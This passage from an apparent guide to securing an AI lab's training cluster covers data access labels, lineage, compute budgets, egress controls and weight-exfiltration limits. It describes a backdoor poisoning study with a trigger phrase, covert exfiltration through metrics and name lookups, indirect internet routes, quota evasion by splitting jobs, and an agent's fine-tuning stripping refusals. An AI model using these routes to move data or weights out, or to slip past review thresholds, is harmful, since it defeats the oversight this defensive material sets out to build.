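Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times. In practice, the training code caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

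The unit of protection matters as much as ε. If a patient has 20 records in M and the guarantee protects only single records, an ε of 1 per record becomes 20 for the patient, and the factor e^ε rises to about 485 million. Ana should ask for protection per patient.

Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for private or sensitive data. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it as a form of access control because its guarantee is only probabilistic, and they consider access control absolute. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because differential privacy limits what a model reveals about one patient, which could justify a lower sensitivity, but doesn't change the permitted purposes. The hospitals agreed to medical research, so building a product on their records would break that agreement even if the product revealed nothing in them.

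A release review relies on testing and judgement instead. Someone other than the submitter attacks the finished model, reads a sample of its outputs and advises the owner whether to lower the label. If the attack extracts none of 10,000 randomly chosen records, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, using the common 95% bound of three divided by the sample size. If M has 200,000 records, up to 60 could therefore be extractable, and the bound applies only to the attack the reviewer tried. Such a result might be enough to share the model with another cleared team, but hardly enough to publish it.

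### Keeping the data in separate components

The laboratory can also avoid mixing the data. Jayaraman and colleagues group records that require the same credentials into security domains and train an adapter for each domain. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. When someone sends a query, the system checks that person's rights and switches on only the permitted adapters. The laboratory could add one adapter for M and another for C to a model trained on W. The refused job on C and M would become two permitted jobs, provided that nobody ever used the adapters together.

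To check that the separation worked, the researchers tested whether an auditor could tell which texts the active adapter had learned from. A score of 1 means perfect identification and 0.5 means guessing, so high scores show that the system had switched on the right adapter. With one domain active, the average scores were 0.93 or higher on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a set of medical questions whose domains were very similar, the score on the weakest test was 0.77.

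Users with access to several domains are harder to serve. Switching on two adapters at once or merging them made the answers worse. Training a new adapter on the combined data worked best, but the number of domain combinations grows quickly, from seven for three domains to 1,023 for ten. *Permissioned LLMs* acknowledges that its methods don't scale well beyond a handful of domains. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) instead merges the responses of the permitted adapters without extra training, and reports strong isolation.

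The components in FlexOlmo are larger. Each data owner trains a module alongside a fixed copy of a public model and contributes the module without sharing the data. Adding modules for seven datasets gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks, and removing the news module affected little besides news writing. The 0.7% extraction rate came from a model of this kind, so a module trained on M still needs M's label.

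*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that separating privileged knowledge cleanly from general abilities is nearly impossible without making the model worse. This is a serious problem for a model already trained on mixed data, but less so for an adapter trained on only one domain. Telling a model to refuse certain users is easier but gives much weaker protection. Jayaraman and colleagues found a prompt-based version ineffective, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models may appear to follow access rules and then fail on real data or detailed policies.

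### Permission to change the data

Reading M and changing M need separate permissions, and default settings can get both wrong. On Nebius's clusters, the usual default lets everyone read a new file and the owner's group write to it. If Ana copied M into a new folder under that default, Ben could read it and the whole medical team could change it. In the guide, users who need to change the shared read-only folder run the command with administrator powers, which gives them far more access than they need. A better arrangement would be a role that can only add a new version of one dataset, with the dataset owner's approval.

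Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In his strict version, a process may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Applied literally, this would forbid training any important model on W, since anyone with a website can contribute to it. The laboratory could instead give each output the integrity of its least trustworthy input, and require more testing of low-integrity models before deployment.

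*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) shows how little write access an attacker needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using more text for larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

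The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless, and the largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The researchers did not test whether the attack would survive realistic safety training, and in a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened it. But the result undermines the assumption that a big dataset dilutes a small attack. Suppose W has 100 million documents and 250 are malicious. Someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing a malicious one.

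C may be the more exposed dataset because customers write it, so anyone who talks to the product can in effect add training data for the nightly job. The product team should limit how many examples one customer can contribute and test each new model before deploying it.

### Pinning a dataset

A job request should name its dataset by cryptographic hash, so that the approval does not carry over if someone changes the files before the job starts. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint.

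A dataset usually has many files, so the laboratory hashes each file and then hashes the list of results. The label and the approval both refer to that final hash. If the files on the disk no longer match it, the job should not start. Ana's template should specify a particular version of M, because a folder called M may hold different records next month. The nightly job needs new conversations every day, so its template can specify how to build the dataset and record the hash of each night's copy.

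Pinning also makes an experiment repeatable. But a hash shows only that the data haven't changed since approval, so malicious documents that were already there will pass. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the list can keep the same hash while the pages change, so the laboratory has to download the pages and hash those.

### Orders to delete a model

Sometimes the laboratory learns only after training that it should not have used certain data. In such cases the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica settlement, which covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed even partly with illegally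 collected user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement calling the Everalbum case a "course correction", because earlier decisions had let offenders keep technology that got much of its value from such data.

Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, describes later orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast. The FTC may now be less inclined to use this remedy. Law360 reports that Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions "the more extreme measures", although he said that no option had been ruled out.

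The words "in part" make these orders hard to obey without lineage, the record of which data, code and earlier models went into a model. Suppose one hospital reveals that it had no right to share 1,200 of the records in the March version of M. Ana used that version to train model A. Her agent later fine-tuned A on W to make model B, and a colleague used B to write imaginary patient histories and trained model D on them. The request for D mentioned neither M nor A. If the laboratory searches its job requests for M, it will find A but miss B and D.

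A usable lineage record lists the hashes of every job's datasets, starting model, code and outputs. The laboratory can then find every job that used the March version of M, then every job that used those jobs' outputs, and so on until it finds no more. The search has to include intermediate checkpoints, since they may contain the same records as the final model. Lawyers can argue about whether an order covers D only if the laboratory knows where D came from.

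The amount of computation needed to remove data depends on where the data entered. Shi and colleagues note that developers have limited ability to remove the effect of particular data after ordinary training, so it is usually safest to delete the model and retrain. Ana's fine-tuning job used 640 GPU-hours. The public model in FlexOlmo took 512 H100 GPUs three days, or 36,864 GPU-hours, and retraining it would also mean repeating the work on everything built from it. A laboratory therefore has good reason to add sensitive data late, or in a component that it can delete separately.

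Lineage should be a condition of authorisation, because without it the cluster cannot work out the output's label or find the output later. If a job's starting model has no lineage, the cluster should refuse the job. Downloaded models need an exception, since their developers rarely publish a full list of training data. For these, an owner can read the licence and any available documentation, assign a label, record the file's hash, and start the lineage there. If the laboratory later discovers 250 malicious documents in an old copy of W, it can use the lineage records to identify which models were trained on them.

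## Setting compute budgets

Restricting the data a job can read does not limit how much hardware it uses. A laboratory limits compute because its teams want more GPUs than it has, and because someone should approve a very large training run before it starts. Schedulers divide GPUs between teams well, but they are much worse at limiting the total compute used to train a model. They count compute by job and by account, and one model can be trained across many jobs and several accounts.

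### Three limits

The medical team may hold up to 256 GPUs at once. Over 30 days, that allows 256 × 24 × 30 = 184,320 GPU-hours, which the laboratory sets as the team's monthly budget. The laboratory also caps each job at 64 GPUs for 72 hours, or 4,608 GPU-hours. The team can run four jobs of that size at once, and 40 would use up the monthly budget. Ana's fine-tuning job, at 640 GPU-hours, uses about a third of one percent of the budget.

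Without the job cap, Ana could run a single job on all 256 GPUs for a month. Without the limit on GPUs held at once, she could start 16 jobs of the maximum size and fill the whole cluster. The monthly budget matters once the team can borrow other teams' idle GPUs, since 256 GPUs alone cannot supply more than 184,320 GPU-hours a month. It also limits the loss if someone steals an account.

*Budgets as code with Flyte, OpenLineage, and Marquez* (Prakash and Sahoo, 2026) cites a public cloud price that works out to $3.933 per H100 GPU-hour. At that price, the medical team's compute for the month would cost about $725,000, and Ana's job would cost about $2,500.

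| Limit | Medical team | Slurm setting | Kueue, a queueing layer for Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs held at once | 256 | GrpTRES | Nominal quota, plus anything borrowed |
| GPU-hours in 30 days | 184,320 | GrpTRESMins | Past use affects only the order of the queue |
| Size of one job | 64 GPUs for 72 hours | MaxTRESPerJob and MaxWallDurationPerJob | A time limit; the GPU cap needs a separate check |

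### Slurm's settings and their defaults

Slurm attaches limits to accounts, which usually stand for teams, and to the users within them. Jobs also run under quality-of-service classes, which are named sets of limits and priorities. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines the settings in the table. GrpTRES caps the total trackable resources (TRES), such as processors, memory and GPUs, that an account's running jobs can use at one time, and a job that would exceed the cap waits in the queue. GrpTRESMins caps accumulated use in resource-minutes, so the medical team's budget becomes 11,059,200 GPU-minutes.

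An administrator could also cap a job's GPU-minutes instead of its size and running time. A cap of 276,480 GPU-minutes is the same 4,608 GPU-hours, but it would let Ana take all 256 GPUs for 18 hours.

Google Cloud's *Tutorial* sets compute limits for a team with an intern. The team may hold six machines, its ordinary class allows two machines per job, and a stricter class allows the intern only one. The tutorial makes the stricter class the intern's default but leaves the ordinary class on the account's list, so the intern could probably get two machines by requesting that class. Restricting the intern properly requires removing the ordinary class from the ones the intern may choose.

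By default, Slurm doesn't enforce limits on accounts and users until an administrator turns on the AccountingStorageEnforce setting. With basic enforcement, it starts jobs as long as any budget remains and kills them when the budget runs out. If the medical team has 3,000 GPU-hours left and Ana starts a 64-GPU job that requests 72 hours, Slurm will kill the job after about 47 hours, or sooner if her colleagues are running jobs too. The "safe" option prevents this by starting a job only if the remaining budget covers its full requested time.

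A limit on one type of GPU also does not apply when a request leaves out the type. If Dmitri limits Ben to eight H100s and Ben asks for 64 GPUs without specifying a type, he may get 64 H100s. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and provides a short script that rejects such requests.

The monthly budget has a less obvious problem. Slurm uses the same usage figures to decide whose jobs go first, and it reduces them over time so that old use counts for less. Palancher, in *Announcing slurm-quota*, a January 2026 message to Slurm's mailing list, points out that this gradually releases the limit. Suppose the half-life is seven days. A team that uses r GPU-hours every day approaches a recorded total of:

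r × 7 / ln 2 ≈ 10.1 r

The medical team at full use consumes 6,144 GPU-hours a day, so its recorded total would level off at about 62,000, well below the 184,320 limit. It could run 768 GPUs, three times its share, for more than six weeks before Slurm stopped it. A class with the NoDecay flag keeps the full count, which an administrator can set back to zero each month.

### Borrowing idle GPUs

Fixed shares waste hardware when teams don't use their full allocation. If the medical team uses an average of 160 of its 256 GPUs, the idle capacity amounts to 69,120 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Most queueing systems therefore let teams borrow each other's unused GPUs.

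Kueue gives each team a queue with a nominal quota and groups queues into cohorts, whose members can use each other's spare quota. In an example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, two teams have quotas of 9 and 12 processors. When the second team is idle, the first can use all 21, but a borrowing limit of 1 would restrict it to 10. If the laboratory's three teams formed a cohort without limits, the medical team could use all 1,024 GPUs when the other two were idle. A borrowing limit of 128 would restrict it to 384. The language team could also set a lending limit to reserve some of its GPUs for itself.

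Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out training clusters as SageMaker HyperPod, whose task governance feature works in much the same way. According to AWS's *Policies*, only teams that lend can borrow, and they can borrow up to 500% of their own allocation. For the medical team that would be 1,280 GPUs, more than the whole cluster, so the highest setting would not limit its borrowing at all. AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod now supports idle resource sharing for dynamic cluster utilization* (2026) introduces borrowing limits in absolute numbers. These are safer because they don't rise when someone increases a team's quota.

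The lender also needs a way to get its GPUs back, such as preemption, which stops a running job to make room for another. By default, Kueue does not preempt other teams' jobs, so the language team could wait up to 72 hours for GPUs it had lent. If an administrator turns reclaiming on, Kueue prefers to evict jobs from queues that are borrowing, then jobs with the lowest priority, then the ones it admitted most recently, according to Kueue's *Preemption*. On HyperPod, the lending team can preempt borrowers by default.

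An evicted job loses whatever it has computed since its last checkpoint. If Ana's job saves every two hours on 64 GPUs, an eviction wastes 64 GPU-hours on average and 128 at worst. Google Cloud's example gives the evicted job ten seconds before it goes back into the queue, which may be too little time to write a large checkpoint. Borrowed GPUs are best for jobs that save often and have no deadline.

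The laboratory also has to restrict preemption. In the tutorial, the user who was an intern a few steps earlier receives an "urgent" priority class, whose jobs displace ordinary ones. If everyone can mark a job urgent, most people will do so before a conference deadline. Carla could hold the permission to mark the medical team's jobs urgent.

If borrowed time counts fully against the monthly budget, teams have less reason to borrow and the GPUs stay idle. Slurm's UsageFactor setting can record half of a job's time, or none of it. A discount seems sensible for a team's budget, but the laboratory should record the full amount for the model, since borrowed GPUs train it just as much.

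### Budgets over time in Kubernetes

Kueue's quotas limit only what a team holds at a given moment, which can disadvantage large jobs. NVIDIA describes a team that keeps submitting small jobs that take GPUs as they become free, while another team's large job waits indefinitely for enough of them. The scheduler can correct this if it takes past use into account.

Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* describes such a memory. Jobs from queues with low past use go first, and admitting a job immediately raises its queue's recorded use, so a team can't get 100 jobs admitted before the figures update. Recorded use decays over time. Red Hat (2026) gives a default half-life of 30 minutes for its version of Kueue, while the example in Kueue's own documentation uses a week. With a 30-minute half-life, a team that filled the cluster yesterday looks the same as one that used nothing. Kueue still admits a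 heavy user's job if nobody else is waiting, so the feature affects the order of jobs but doesn't enforce a budget.

Prakash and Sahoo, engineers at Apple and Oracle, describe how to add a hard budget. Before a job starts, the software multiplies the job's GPU count by its expected hours, compares the resulting GPU-hours with the remaining balance, and reserves them. When the job ends, the software replaces the reservation with actual use. A job with no label for its team and cost centre fails the check, because the label identifies the budget to charge.

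The software has to check the balance and reserve the hours in one step. Suppose the medical team has 5,000 GPU-hours left, and Ana and her agent each submit a job that needs 4,608 in the same second. If the software checks both jobs before it reserves any hours, both will pass. Prakash and Sahoo present a design but don't report how well it worked on a real cluster.

### Sharing processors and memory

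A job that prepares patient records may need only one GPU but most of a machine's memory. Nobody can then use the machine's other GPUs, although the GPU quota shows them as free. AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* explains how to set separate quotas for accelerators, processors and memory. If an administrator enters only the number of GPUs, the service sets the processor and memory quotas in proportion.

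An equal share is harder to define when users need different mixes of resources. Comparing users by the sum of their percentages of each resource can leave someone worse off than if the cluster had been split equally. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed comparing them by dominant share instead. A user's dominant resource is the one she holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is her dominant share. The scheduler gives the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

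Their example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's is processors, at 1/3 per task. If A runs x tasks and B runs y, their dominant shares are equal when:

2x/9 = y/3

The processors run out when x + 3y = 9. The solution is x = 3 and y = 2. User A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and user B gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so each holds two thirds of the resource they need most. The remaining 4 GB stay unused because no processors are left.

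Under this policy, users cannot get more by misstating what they need. Ghodsi and colleagues show why that matters with two real cases. One cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of task, and users who found one quota too low disguised their tasks as the other kind. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, so users ran loops that did nothing useful. A laboratory that takes GPUs away from teams with low utilisation should expect similar behaviour.

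*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, an extension of the theory by Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, notes that the theory assumes each user needs resources in fixed proportions. Training code is often more flexible, because it can save memory by recomputing intermediate results. The theory also takes the list of users as given. If every AI agent counted as a user, Ana could increase her share by starting a second agent, so shares should belong to teams. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* compares dominant shares between queues, which fits this rule as long as each team has one queue.

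### Effects on waiting times

The measurements from the Hong Kong campus cluster concern the order of the queue more than quotas. Xu and colleagues replayed a busy week on 128 GPUs in a simulator and calculated how many GPUs the scheduler assigned as a percentage of the number it could have assigned, given demand and capacity.

| Queueing rule | GPUs assigned | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
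| Strict order of arrival | 75.1% | 1.32 hours | 7.4 hours |
| The cluster's own rule | 96% | 0.81 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Shortest job first | 96.5% | 0.64 hours | 10.2 hours |

The cluster's own scheduler mostly runs jobs in order of arrival. When the first job is too big for the free GPUs, smaller jobs behind it may use them, but only until they have taken as many GPUs as the first job requested. The cluster also reserves some machines for small jobs. Running the shortest jobs first did slightly better on average, but the simulation used exact running times for that rule, which a real scheduler doesn't have.

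All three simulations kept the cluster's limit of 24 hours per job, so they don't show the drawbacks of the limit itself. The limit applies whenever a job has been waiting for more than an hour. Anyone who needs longer has to save a checkpoint and submit a new job that continues from it. The researchers compare this to a library book, which a reader can renew if nobody has reserved it.

Even when most GPUs are assigned to jobs, they may be doing little work. On the same cluster, jobs spread over eight machines averaged only 25% GPU utilization, perhaps because the machines spent much of their time waiting for each other. A budget in GPU-hours counts the time a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it well.

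### Splitting a large run

Suppose the laboratory requires a second person to approve any job above 5,000 GPU-hours. The medical team's jobs cannot exceed 4,608, so none will need this approval. Ana trains a model for 4,000 GPU-hours, saves a checkpoint and submits another job that continues from it. Each job takes 62.5 hours on 64 GPUs. After twelve jobs, a little over 31 days later, the model has had 48,000 GPU-hours of training, almost ten times the threshold, and nobody has reviewed it. She has used only about a quarter of the team's monthly budget.

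Ana may not be trying to evade anything by splitting her run into smaller jobs. Hong Kong's operators advise their users to do this, and experienced users automate it. An AI agent that had to finish a long run under a job cap would probably do the same. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since Ana could split the run into even smaller jobs.

The count therefore has to follow the model through its lineage. For a model m:

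T(m) = sum of the GPU-hours of every job in the lineage of m

Each job counts once, even if it appears twice in the lineage. This can happen when someone trains two models from the same checkpoint and then averages their weights.

Applying the threshold directly to T(m) would create too much work for reviewers. If the laboratory's general language model took 40,000 GPU-hours to train, every later fine-tuning job, even a ten-minute one, would start above the threshold. The lineage record should therefore also show the GPU-hours spent training a model since its last approval. Ana's first job would pass at 4,000. Her second would take the count to 8,000, so it would wait for Carla's approval. If Carla approved a plan for 48,000 GPU-hours, the remaining ten jobs could run without further review, but a thirteenth would wait.

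A lineage total doesn't count parallel jobs whose models are discarded. If Ana starts twelve jobs from the same checkpoint with different settings, each using 4,000 GPU-hours, and keeps only the best model, that model's lineage total rises by 4,000 GPU-hours even though she used 48,000. Searches like this are normal, so the laboratory might not want to stop them, but a budget for each project would at least show how much compute they use.

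Restarted jobs can also go uncounted. Slurm doesn't repeat the submission check when it puts a job back in the queue, and Palancher acknowledges that his quota tool cannot stop such jobs from exceeding the limit. Prakash and Sahoo's design keeps one identifier for a run across retries. Copying a checkpoint to a new folder doesn't reset the count, because the hash stays the same. The cluster would reject an altered copy because it would have no lineage.

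### Legal thresholds in GPU-hours

Laws on large models count arithmetic operations, so the laboratory has to convert them:

GPU-hours = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

An H100 can perform roughly 989 trillion floating-point operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| Operations | Legal meaning | GPU-hours | Time on all 1,024 GPUs |
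|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guideline for identifying a general-purpose model | 70,000 | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 7.0 million | 286 days |
| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier model | 70 million | 7.8 years |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Approving a 286-day run might therefore be enough to start the two weeks. The provider must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

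California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year, the developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

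The laboratory is far from both of these thresholds, but it could easily reach the lowest one in the table. The medical team's monthly budget provides about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. If the team used it to train a general language model and released the model in the EU, the laboratory would probably have to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy.

Both laws also add up compute across jobs. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Lineage records therefore need to cover jobs that only generate text, if another model will train on that text.

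The conversion between operations and GPU-hours is approximate because it depends on utilisation, the fraction of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves. At 30% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take 9.4 million GPU-hours, and at 50% they take 5.6 million. Many monitoring tools instead report the fraction of time the GPU was doing anything at all, which can be much higher. The conversion also depends on the hardware, since a newer GPU does more in an hour. Kueue's *Share Quotas Across Resource Flavors* shows how to charge different GPUs at different rates, with 100 credits for Nvidia's A100, 40 for the older V100 and 10 for the smaller T4.

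### Counting the starting model

Compute is a convenient measure of risk. The laboratory can estimate it before a job starts, the scheduler already records it, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But a job's own compute is a poor guide to the resulting model's capability if the job starts from a model that is already capable.

Suppose the language team trains a small model from scratch for 30,000 GPU-hours, and Ben downloads an open-weights model that took 10²⁵ operations to train and fine-tunes it for 200 GPU-hours. Under the 5,000 GPU-hour threshold, the language team's job goes to a reviewer and Ben's runs without review. But Ben's model is probably far more capable, and his fine-tuning may have removed its refusals, as the agent's fine-tuning did in Irregular's experiment.

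The EU's rules don't close this gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model Ben downloaded, that would be about 2.3 million GPU-hours. His job used less than 0.01% of that. The limit is reasonable for deciding which company must write the documentation, but it would be a poor way to decide which jobs need further review.

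The laboratory should therefore record an estimate of training compute when it registers a downloaded model. If the developer hasn't published one, a common approximation for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would have used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ben's job could then go to a reviewer because of its starting model, even if the job itself is short. Many jobs at the laboratory will start from capable models, so routine jobs should run from approved templates.

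Even this total can understate a model's capability. A small model that learned from a stronger model's answers may be much more capable than its own training compute suggests, and developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same number of operations. Test results are a better guide to a starting model's capability than the compute estimate, but the laboratory may have only the estimate if it hasn't tested the model.

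## Limiting where a job may send its results

Even a small job can produce a valuable model, or one that contains patient records, so the laboratory also has to control where results go. Ana's request names one output folder in the medical team's storage, but her script will probably send results to several other places.

### What a job emits

| Output | Usual destination | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|
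| Checkpoints | The declared folder | Weights, including any records they have memorised |
| Metrics | Log files and an experiment tracker | Loss, accuracy, GPU use |
| Debug logs | Log files and the terminal | File paths, error messages, the record that caused a crash |
| Sample outputs | An experiment tracker | Generated text, possibly with patients' details |
| Temporary files | The machine's own disk | Batches of training data |
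| Uploads | A model hub, which is a website for sharing models | Weights, settings, sometimes the dataset |
| Network requests | Any server the machine can reach | Anything the code puts in them |

Experiment trackers are easy to overlook. They store records of training runs, often on the vendor's servers, so that researchers can compare the runs. *Wandb*, a page in the documentation for the training library fastai, describes an add-on that sends losses, settings and sample predictions to a tracker made by the company Weights & Biases. It also sends the dataset and the checkpoint if the user asks. According to the company's developer guide, the tracker logs any console output, including error messages. If Ana's script crashes on a badly formatted record in M and prints that record, the vendor may receive a patient's details without anyone having decided to send them.

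Malicious code can hide other data in a job's metrics. A single metric sent as a 32-bit number once a second for ten hours could carry 144 kilobytes, enough for about 29 patient records of five kilobytes each. If the tracker rounded the metric to three digits and accepted one value a minute, the metric could carry only about 750 bytes in the same time. The tighter limit is probably worth the inconvenience only when people outside the medical team can see the metrics of a job on M.

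The output folder in Ana's request doesn't limit where her job sends its results, because it is only a setting that her script reads. The script, or a library it imports, can write a file somewhere else or connect to a server. Results can also leave after the job has ended. The Weights & Biases tracker has an offline mode that saves a run to disk for later upload, so Ana could train without a connection, copy the files to her laptop and upload them a week later. The laboratory should therefore stop people from downloading the logs and samples of jobs on M to personal computers.

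### Destinations for each label

The laboratory first has to list where each kind of result may go. It can attach each list to the label that a job's outputs inherit from its inputs. A job that uses both W and M then follows M's list.

| Destination | Outputs from W | Outputs from M | Outputs from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team storage | Any team | Medical team | Product team |
| Tracker inside the cluster | Any project | Medical projects | Product projects |
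| Open folder | Yes | No | No |
| Shared model registry | After review | Medical section, after review | Product section, after review |
| Outside tracker | Metrics only | No | No |
| Public model hub | With the owner's approval | No | No |

The laboratory lacked the rule in the third row when it checked Ana's dataset and output folder separately. The second row is practical because customers can also install the Weights & Biases tracker on their own infrastructure.

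Each entry in the list of allowed destinations should name an account as well as a service. If the rule allows only a model hub's web address, the job can upload to any account there, not just the laboratory's. Cloud storage has the same problem, because a laboratory's files and a stranger's may share an address. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the company's cloud policies prevent anyone from writing model weights to storage outside its security perimeter, so a job cannot send them to another customer's storage at the same provider.

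### Storage that a job can write to but not share

Permission to save a file often includes permission to share it. On Linux, a file's owner can change who may read it, so if Ana's job runs under her account, one line in the script can make a checkpoint readable by everyone. Other users still cannot reach the checkpoint if it is inside a folder they do not have permission to enter. In cloud storage, administrators can usually let a job create files without letting it change access rules or make sharing links.

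Ana's job needs permission to create new checkpoints and read its own earlier ones so it can resume after an interruption. It doesn't need permission to delete or overwrite other people's. The cluster should also wipe each machine's temporary files when a job ends, or Ben's next job on that machine might have access to patient records left there.

These limits are less useful if someone steals the job's credentials and uses them elsewhere. Anthropic's controls reject any operation on a sensitive resource if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Someone who stole the credentials for the medical team's storage would also need a way into the laboratory's network.

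### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Egress is network traffic that leaves the cluster. Under a deny-by-default rule, the firewall drops every outgoing connection except those to a short list of allowed destinations. In 2024, OpenAI described using this rule in its research environment. It kept the list short by using private links, which connect the environment to cloud services without going over the internet.

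Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. Anthropic is describing its own systems and has not published its list of exceptions. Outsiders therefore can't judge how restrictive the rule is in practice, because one broad exception could undo most of it.

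A job can sometimes use a shared service to reach destinations that aren't on the list of exceptions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) explains that the workloads in that incident had no direct internet access but could reach shared services that provided an indirect route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the service as Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages. When the laboratory reviews its rules, it therefore has to check which services each job can reach and what those services can reach in turn. If a tracker inside the cluster can send email or call another company's servers, a job may be able to do so through the tracker.

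OpenAI has since prohibited direct and indirect internet access for its high-risk workloads, except through a cached internet-access service for specific workflows. It has also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundary. High-risk or untrusted code now has one layer of network isolation at its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, and an independent layer at the cluster. Dmitri could set up two independent layers with fairly little work by enforcing the rules both in Kubernetes and on a separate firewall that no account inside Kubernetes can configure.

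Name lookups also need to be restricted. Before a program connects to a website, it normally uses a name server to look up the site's numerical address. The program chooses the name it looks up, so it can put data in the name, and an outside name server will receive that data even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. Jobs on M should use an internal name server that answers lookups only for permitted destinations and forwards no others.

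### Promoting a finished model

Team storage is suitable for unfinished work, but people outside the team will eventually need some of the models. Those models go in a model registry, a catalogue from which staff and products can load them. Neither jobs nor their submitters should be able to write to the registry. Instead, a separate promotion step copies one finished model into it after someone other than the submitter approves it.

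If Ana's ten-hour job saves every two hours, it leaves five checkpoints. She nominates the last one by its hash. The promotion software looks up the checkpoint's lineage and label, and offers only the medical section of the registry. Carla reads the test results and approves the promotion. The software copies the file under its own account and checks the hash again, so Ana cannot substitute another file after Carla approves. The other four checkpoints stay in the team's folder, where the laboratory might delete them after 30 days.

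Promotion is also a good time to check the file format. Files in some checkpoint formats can run code when loaded. If Ana's checkpoint contained such code, it would run with the permissions of anyone who loaded her model. The promotion software should accept only formats that store just numbers and descriptions, or convert the file to one of them on a machine with no other access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions. It is a preliminary draft for laboratories that want to protect their most capable models against the best-resourced state attackers. It calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them from the highest of its five clearance levels. The laboratory can enforce this with an approval workflow or by giving each approver only part of a cryptographic key. A workflow is easier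 to run, but Dmitri might be able to bypass it because he administers the software. He couldn't bypass the split key if he held neither part.

### Limiting the volume of outbound data

Controls on destinations fail if an attacker breaks into the firewall or takes over a permitted server, but a limit on the volume of data sent can still help. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they attacked it.

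Greenblatt worked out an early version of the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), for servers that answer users' queries. In May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced preliminary bandwidth controls around the company's model weights. Under these controls, security systems can detect unusual outbound traffic and block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult for a thief to remove a model before being detected. It also found that setting the limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. A smaller laboratory might benefit from this inventory of outbound data sooner than from the limits themselves.

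Transfer time is the file's size in bits divided by the transfer rate in bits per second. A model with one trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes.

| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
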